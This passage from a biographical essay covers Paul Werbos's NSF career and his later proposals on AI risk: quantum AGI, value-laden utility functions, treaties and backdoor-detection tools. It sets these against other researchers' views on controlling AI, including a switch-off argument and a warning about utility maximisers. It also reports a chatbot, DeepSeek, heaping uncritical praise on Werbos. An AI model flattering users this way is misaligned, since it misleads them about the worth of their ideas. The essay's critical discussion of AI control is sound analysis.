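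The NSF hired Werbos to run two programs, one for neural networks and another, Emerging Technologies Initiation, for new subjects that did not fit its existing divisions. He says that a deputy director of engineering also sent him the proposals nobody else could understand, which looked like perpetual motion schemes with equations, and that he enjoyed these very much. He once offered Marvin Minsky a small exploratory grant to study what recurrent networks could do, a subject Werbos thought people had overlooked in *Perceptrons*, but Minsky never followed up.

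In his most visible early work, Werbos brought neural network researchers together with control engineers, who design the systems that steer aircraft and run factories. *Neural Networks for Control* (1990), which he edited with Thomas Miller and Richard Sutton, already a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, came out of a 1988 NSF workshop in New Hampshire. A second NSF workshop, in 2002, led to the *Handbook of Learning and Approximate Dynamic Programming*, whose editors included Sutton's former supervisor, Andrew Barto. These books introduced Werbos's critic and action networks to engineers who were unlikely to have read his thesis on nationalism.

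AGCI lists Werbos among the group that proposed and led Learning and Intelligent Systems, an NSF-wide initiative. NSF (1997) announced 28 grants worth more than $22.5 million under the initiative. Werbos also started a small-business program on fuel cell and electric cars in 1994, and in 2002 he and John Mankins of NASA set up a joint program on collecting solar power in space.

### The International Neural Network Society

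Werbos was also active in the International Neural Network Society (INNS). According to *IEEE CIS History 1986-1996*, researchers organised the society at the first big neural network conference, in San Diego in 1987. IEEE's *Stephen Grossberg* names Grossberg as its founder and first president. Grossberg had earlier turned down Werbos's request for help with his thesis.

The International Neural Network Society lists Werbos as its president for 1991 and 1992, after Grossberg (from 1987) and Bernard Widrow (1989 and 1990). AGCI calls him one of the "original three two-year Presidents", and the presidents listed after him, from 1993 on, served one year each. In his first year as president, David Rumelhart was general chair of the field's joint conference in Seattle. Werbos chaired the 1994 World Congress on Neural Networks in San Diego and was also elected to the society's governing board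 after his presidency.

### The grant to Ng and LeCun

By far his largest claim as a funder concerns the program Cognitive Optimization and Prediction (COPN), which AGCI credits him with starting and leading. NSF's call for proposals, *Emerging Frontiers in Research and Innovation 2008 (EFRI-2008)* (2007), lists him as the contact for the topic and the first of its seven program directors.

The call closely resembles his 1972 proposal. Its goal was for engineers and neuroscientists to find out how vertebrate brains learn to predict and to make good decisions, and to turn their findings into general-purpose algorithms. It concentrated on abilities that people share with mice, and left out language and symbolic reasoning. Each team needed a systems engineer in charge, a neuroscientist, and a specialist in either brain-like chips or the technology for studying neurons, and had to test its ideas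 on a hard engineering problem. The call mentions the game of Go as an acceptable test, more than eight years before Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players.

NSF's *FY 2008 Awards Announcement* lists four COPN grants. Andrew Ng of Stanford led one, "Deep learning in the mammalian visual cortex", with Yann LeCun of New York University, Ed Boyden of MIT and Yang Dan of Berkeley. The other three were for growing and training nerve cells on a chip, working out how the brain controls the hand, and using living neural networks to predict the behaviour of a power grid. The call had set aside $22 million for about eleven four-year awards across two topics, so Ng's team probably received around $2 million. Neurotree's *Yann LeCun* dates the grant from 2008 to 2014.

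Werbos told Mind Matters that this grant was "the birth of the deep learning revolution". He says opponents called the proposal not innovative enough because it applied old algorithms to old problems, and that someone threatened to sue him if he funded it. He found a way to argue for an exception under the rules. Ng's team then broke several records, and Ng took the results to Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had been taught as a student that neural networks did not work. To Save the World repeats the claim that the grant started the deep learning revolution, which it dates to 2009.

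The grant was real, and Werbos deserves credit for it. It went to two people who became leaders of the field, at a time when many computer scientists had dismissed neural networks. If his account of the objections is right, he also showed good judgement, because the algorithms that critics correctly called old were about to become extremely useful.

The project's stated aims fit the claim less well. According to the abstract on Grantome, the main purpose was to test whether the brain learns using only local signals, as most models of the time assumed. If the experiments showed that it does not, neuroscientists would have a reason to take methods like backpropagation more seriously. Better image processing was "an additional goal".

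The same abstract shows that deep learning was already under way. It describes plans to use the best existing neural networks and new models of "deep belief learning", a reference to the deep belief networks that Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues had introduced in 2006. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, had been funding a group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio since 2004. LeCun had developed convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, at Bell Labs around 1989 to read handwritten postcodes. Werbos admits that when he first heard of them they were "something I wasn't backing".

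A different team, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto, convinced most of the field in 2012 with a convolutional network they entered in the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify the objects in photographs. Allowed five guesses per picture, the network was wrong about 15 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. It relied on more than a million labelled images and on two graphics processors, chips made for video games that are also very good at the arithmetic neural networks need. Ng's group at Stanford had been among the first to train deep networks on such chips, in 2009, and this is probably the best argument for Werbos's version. But the Toronto team used its own methods, LeCun's much older design and a set of images from elsewhere, so deep learning would very likely have taken off at about the same time without COPN.

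The grant's clearest route to influence is through Ng, who helped start Google's deep learning project in 2011. If COPN gave Ng results he could show to Brin, it may have helped bring Google into deep learning sooner. This account comes from Werbos. Brin later admitted that neural networks had surprised him, but that doesn't establish which results changed his mind or who paid for them.

### The Senate and retirement

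In 2009, the year after the COPN awards, Werbos went to work in Congress as a Brookings Fellow, through a program that places federal officials in congressional offices. He joined the staff of Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania, and *To Save the World* lists his responsibilities there as climate, energy, space policy and cybersecurity. He had already given talks on energy to congressional staff for the IEEE. The fellowship was temporary, and in 2011 Live Science's *Describing Human Intelligence with Math*, a profile produced with the NSF, described him as an NSF program director for engineering.

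Werbos retired from the NSF on 14 February 2015. He calls the agency, at its best, "the greatest temple of truth in the history of humanity". He credits Vannevar Bush, the engineer whose 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier* led to its creation, and staff who tried every year to do the job better. He thinks it went wrong in about 2013, when the deans and physicists lost their power to protect it and "stakeholders" with money and political friends took their place. In 2014 he attended two meetings with stakeholders who had very large sums at stake. They wanted things from him that the NSF had not provided before, and he decided he would rather retire than provide them.

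He doesn't name these people or explain what they wanted, so nobody can check the story. He blames corruption in Washington but calls this a theory, and he says friends at the agency blamed President Obama or a Republican politician instead.

Werbos also says that at a 2014 conference he presented a plan for building a machine with the general learning ability of a mouse. By his account, China responded with a new research program, while an American intelligence official in the audience said the work had to stop in the United States, and it did. Werbos spoke to the official but never learned the official's reasons, and he describes his evidence about what happened next as circumstantial.

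## What has he argued about the future of AI since he left government?

Since retiring from the National Science Foundation in 2015, Werbos has written a great deal about whether humanity will survive. He thinks the greatest danger comes from AI and the internet together, and that people will need a new and more powerful kind of AI to overcome it. His blog explains these views at length but offers much less evidence for the technology he proposes.

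### A threat from the whole network

In *Internet requirements for human survival and issues beyond our solar system*, Werbos (2022) listed the four biggest threats to human survival in the coming century as the misuse of nuclear technology, the misuse of biotechnology, climate change, and the combination of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the internet of things. AGI is AI that can handle new problems of any kind about as well as people or better. The internet of things is the growing number of internet-connected devices, such as cars, cameras and factory machines. He called the combination of the two "by far the worst" of the four threats, more than ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

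In his view, cyberwarfare, unemployment above 70 per cent and a collapse of the world economy would all be symptoms of one deeper problem. When many fast systems affect one another, a small decision in one place can have enormous effects somewhere else. He compares this with Robert May's *Stability and Complexity in Model Ecosystems*, a mathematical study from 1973. May imagined a large ecosystem in which species affect each other at random. If there are S species, a fraction C of the possible links exist, and σ is the typical strength of a link, the system is almost always stable when:

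σ√(SC) < 1

With 100 species, links of strength 0.2 and one possible link in ten present, the left side is about 0.63, so the system settles down after a disturbance. If half the possible links exist, the figure rises to 1.41 and the system becomes unstable. So adding connections can be dangerous even when each one is weak. But Werbos overstates the result when he says that most of May's cases ended in extinction. "Unstable" here means that a small disturbance grows, which may or may not cause extinctions. May's result also assumes random connections, and engineers don't connect the internet at random.

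Werbos developed the argument in The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023). The Millennium Project, an organisation that studies the future, gathered the views of 55 people on how to govern AGI and arranged them under 22 questions. Some wrote answers or gave interviews, and the project took others' views from their online statements. Werbos's answers appear under five of the questions. He sat on the organisation's planning committee and belonged to its AGI team, so he was not an outside expert.

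### The minefield

In those answers, Werbos describes humanity's situation using J, the value function from his work on adaptive dynamic programming (ADP). He thinks humanity's J has "needle in a haystack" or "minefield" features, meaning that good choices are rare or that disasters lie between them.

A made-up example shows the problem. Suppose there are nine possible policies, each slightly different from its neighbours:

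| Policy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (J) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −100 | −100 | 5 | 10 | 6 |

A government that starts at policy 0 gains 1 from each of its first three steps. If it judges by experience, it will take a fourth step, which is a catastrophe. A more careful government that checks the next policy before adopting it would stop at 3. It would be safe for the moment, but it would never discover the much better policy at 7. To get there, it would have to skip 4 and 5 and know which policy to adopt instead.

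J is hard to maximize because it has several peaks with pits between them. Werbos calls it "highly nonmonotonic", meaning that it goes both up and down, but so does a single smooth hill, and anyone can find the top of that by walking uphill. He later used the more accurate word "nonconvex".

This is close to Minsky's old complaint that backpropagation could get stuck. Large neural networks mostly avoid that, but a network can make millions of mistakes during training with little harm, while humanity could not recover from trying policy 4 even once.

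The argument is valid if J looks like this, but Werbos gives no data showing that it does. The history of nuclear weapons is mixed evidence. Governments have reduced some of the danger through a series of limited agreements, which suggests that small steps can help, but nobody knows how close they came to a pit.

### Values, treaties and a new internet

Werbos wants engineers to build values into the design of an AI system instead of adding rules afterwards. He would put them in the utility function, U, from which the system learns J. If U counts only profit, the system will learn to value situations that lead to profit and may treat a safety law as an obstacle. If U also counts harm to people, the system will learn to give a lower value to earlier decisions that make harm likely. He compares values that exist only as laws and wishes to "painting happy faces on the outer skin of a killer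 drone". He also wants fixed rules inside the system to prevent conflicts of interest between its parts.

This explains where the values should go but leaves open what they should be. If designers leave something important out of U, a more capable system will just pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Werbos accepts that the results "may be to our liking or not", depending on U and on the rules for how the system deals with people.

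He also proposes a series of international agreements with the force of treaties, negotiated in the spirit of past disarmament talks. The United States and China would have to take part from the start. A new division under the UN Security Council would deal with threats from AGI, the internet and connected devices. The most urgent technical task would be to create open tools for finding backdoors, hidden entrances in hardware or software that let an outsider take control.

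Werbos posted a fuller version of his answers on his blog. In it, he wrote that the NSA, the American electronic intelligence agency, would have to allow certain computer security methods to be made public. The Millennium Project printed "UN Security Agency" instead, which is not a real body, so readers could not tell that he was asking American intelligence to give up secrets. It also expanded his abbreviation "COI" to "certificate of insurance", when he almost certainly meant "conflict of interest".

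The secure hardware and software would support a new internet backbone. The present one relies on TCP/IP, the common rules computers follow to exchange data. The new platform would coordinate its many programs, register people, and give them proper respect. In his 2022 post he had suggested giving a few trusted programs powers that others lack, which he called a "caste system for apps".

He calls the specification for this platform a "cybersocial contract". Werbos (2026) traces the idea to Thomas Schelling, an economist of conflict and bargaining who taught him at Harvard. Suppose two companies are developing AI. If both are careful, each gains 3, and if both rush, each gains 1. If only one rushes, it gains 4 and the careful one gains nothing. Whatever one company does, the other does better by rushing, so both rush and gain 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by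 changing its choice alone. An enforceable fine of 2 for rushing would make caution the better choice for both, and each would then gain 3.

Werbos wants agreements like this to cover AGI systems as well as countries and companies. But a fine works only if somebody can collect it, and he doesn't explain who could enforce the contract against a system much more capable than its enforcers. He also says that humanity should move towards the contract "step by step", through better and better partial agreements. This fits poorly with the minefield argument, in which a series of improvements can end in disaster. He proposes to keep redrawing the map along the way, and wants better machines to help do it.

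### Quantum AGI and the patent

Werbos argues that no existing decision system can cope with a minefield this difficult. Ordinary ADP has the same weakness as the government in the example, because it uses derivatives to improve its actions in small steps. He therefore proposes quantum AGI, which would use quantum hardware to search for good strategies. Its main part would be "quantum RLADP", a quantum version of ADP.

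The hardware would use a form of annealing. Ordinary computers can already run a version called simulated annealing, which escapes from minor peaks by sometimes accepting a worse option. It accepts a drop of size d with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts high and gradually falls. Going from policy 3 to policy 4 is a drop of 104. The program accepts it about one time in eight at a temperature of 50, but only about three times in 100,000 at 10. Falling into the pit harms no one, because the program is exploring a model.

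A quantum annealer represents possible answers as states of a physical device, with the best answer as the state of lowest energy. Engineers start the device in a simple state and change it slowly, and quantum effects can carry it through some energy barriers instead of over them. Kendon and Chancellor (2026) report in *Quantum annealing and condensed matter physics* that existing machines can now solve some physics problems, in addition to the optimisation problems they are usually used for.

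Werbos's own variant is "thermal quantum annealing". Trea's *Paul J. Werbos* lists a US patent for it, number 12,118,434, issued on 15 October 2024. He says the patent makes five broad claims, including one for quantum RLADP and one for quantum prediction, which he hopes will produce sharper images from sensors. A patent does not require a working machine, and nothing in his accounts suggests that anyone has built one. Before the patent was issued, Werbos wrote that other people's simulations of special cases proved the idea worked. But he was still looking for students with enough quantum physics for the next steps, and colleagues were preparing slides for investors.

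Werbos makes his boldest claim for "Quantum Annealing of Things". He says a controller could put a whole aircraft into a quantum superposition, a combination of several possible states, and make the states that lead to a crash fade away. In his mathematics, a state changes over time as e^(ikt), and it fades if k has a suitable imaginary part. Physicists use such values of k to describe systems that leak into their surroundings. The probability that leaves one state has to go somewhere, so making a crash state fade would not make the flight safe. An aircraft also interacts constantly with air, light and heat, which destroys superpositions extremely quickly. This part of the proposal is very unlikely to work.

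Ordinary quantum annealing is far more plausible, but its advantages are limited so far. Lifeboat Foundation's *Quantum Computers Just Outsmarted Supercomputers* (2025) describes a study that found an advantage when the machine only had to come within about 1 per cent or more of the best possible value. That standard would suit Werbos, since a policy worth 9.9 would be almost as good as one worth 10. But success on one set of test problems does not show that the method can plan humanity's future. Schulz, Willsch and Michielsen, in *Learning-Driven Annealing with Adaptive Hamiltonian Modification for Solving Large-Scale Problems*, link many separate runs because current machines allow only short annealing times.

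Quantum computers also face a theoretical limit on search. If nothing about the wrong answers helps to locate the right one, an ordinary computer needs about N tries to search N possibilities, and a quantum computer needs about √N. This speedup is large but may not be enough. A strategy made up of 200 yes-or-no decisions has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ versions, and a quantum computer making a billion tries a second would need about 40 trillion years to search them. Real problems usually have some structure that helps, and quantum computers can sometimes exploit it, but researchers have not shown that they can do so for every difficult decision.

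Speed would not solve the whole problem. Policy 7 is clearly best once the values in the table are known, but humanity doesn't know them, and an annealer can only search the model it has. Werbos partly recognises this, because he also wants more sensors and better prediction. But no system can learn the value of human extinction from past examples, so much would still depend on human judgement and the model's assumptions.

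### Could the cure add to the danger?

The danger Werbos describes could come from ordinary AI, connected devices and companies competing too fast, even without quantum AGI. He proposes quantum AGI as the remedy, and says it "would already be an artificial super intelligence". He concedes that building it "entails serious risks".

He considers those risks worth taking because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Humanity could do nothing in the face of danger, he says, or let an uncontrolled market produce a destructive swarm of apps. He leaves out a third option, deliberately restricting dangerous AI, which several other contributors to the same study recommended.

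Yoshua Bengio thought there was a significant chance that superhuman AI was only a few years away. He wanted independent audits, and he wanted governments to restrict or ban systems with unacceptable risks. Geoffrey Hinton expected general-purpose AI in 20 years or less and said people might never be able to control it. Like Werbos, he expected development to continue, but he wanted the researchers building these systems to run many small experiments before the systems got out of control. That is close to the step-by-step approach Werbos distrusts, though it gives people a chance to find a danger before it becomes serious.

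Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted proof that AI systems would remain safe as they developed, and limits on the permitted types of AI if such proof was too hard to obtain. He also disagreed with Werbos about values. He would make the system uncertain about what people want rather than wire in a fixed U. Suppose the system assigns an action an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its users and a 20 per cent chance of being worth minus 20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the system asks first and the users answer correctly, it can avoid the bad case, and the average rises to 8. This gives it a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off, which a system certain of the wrong U would lack.

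Russell's and Werbos's views were closest on hardware. Russell wanted computers to run only programs with a safety certificate, and Werbos's tools for finding backdoors would make that rule harder to evade. These tools would be useful even if nobody built a quantum AGI, and they are the most practical part of his plan.

Ben Goertzel, who heads the AI company SingularityNET, expected people to reach superhuman AI without quantum computing. He also doubted that Werbos's approach was safe, because he thought an AGI built simply to maximise a utility function "would probably kill everyone". Werbos did not answer the questions about how to correct harmful behaviour that a utility function did not account for, how quantum computing would affect control, or how to stop power becoming more centralised. These gaps matter because he expects a single global platform, and a mistake in its design could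 affect everyone.

His argument also has a timing problem, because people would have to decide whether to build quantum AGI without its help. If humanity's choices are a minefield, that decision is one of them, so his own assumptions make a good case for developing the security tools and agreements first.

### More urgent warnings

His tone has become more alarmed. In *Imminent threat of human global suicide within a decade*, Werbos (2025) wrote on 29 December that new technologies were entering three existing wars and could escalate them enough to end the human species. He compared the situation to the confusion that caused the First World War, but with much more powerful weapons. He blamed particular factions in China and Russia but gave no evidence that readers could check.

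Werbos now presented quantum AGI, combined with better detection of nuclear forces, as the best hope. He had held back technical material so that the US government could begin the work as safely as possible. After losing confidence in the government, he published a message with four papers attached. He evidently believes the technology could be dangerous in the wrong hands, yet he responded to a worsening situation by sharing more of it.

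In early April 2026 he wrote that his best hope was for two new research centres, possibly in Budapest and Virginia, to lead work on the platform. On 11 April he published *Dialogue with world's smartest LLM on what will decide on human extinction* (Werbos, 2026), which contains an exchange with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek that a correspondent had relayed to him. The exchange covered AI, nuclear technology and whether humanity should announce itself to other civilisations. Werbos favoured looking for them first.

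DeepSeek's replies were full of praise, which delighted Werbos. The praise is not independent support for his ideas, because chatbots often agree with their users. One reply included a good question about whether quantum AGI would create new problems in aligning AI with human values. Werbos answered that his invention would improve five information technologies by handling nonconvex problems, but this does not explain how people would keep it safe.

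He has said that rational decisions depend on subjective estimates of probability, but his own estimate of the chance of extinction is unclear. His most specific estimate in this exchange was "much higher than .00001%", which almost anyone who studies the subject would accept.

### Brain recordings and physics

Werbos's other independent work ranges from testable neuroscience to speculation about the soul. In 2016 he and Joshua Davis published a new analysis of recordings that György Buzsáki's laboratory had made from the prefrontal cortex of rats. They reported that the cells fired in a regular cycle of about 153 milliseconds, with activity that seemed to alternate between a forward pass and a backward pass, as in backpropagation. The result is interesting but is weak evidence that brains use backpropagation, because brains have many rhythms and other processes could produce a similar pattern.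 Neuroscientists have not generally adopted the idea, and there is no clear sign of its use in 2026 research. His physics is much more speculative. He accepts the theory, supported by some physicists, that reality splits into many branches, but adds that branches can fade away. He believes that Donald Trump took office again after the 2020 election in a branch that has now almost disappeared. He also believes in a "noosphere", a kind of shared mind in the solar system, and, from personal experience, in qi, a life energy he connects with dark matter. Physicists have found no evidence for either. Werbos has proposed experiments to look for qi but admits they might not work.
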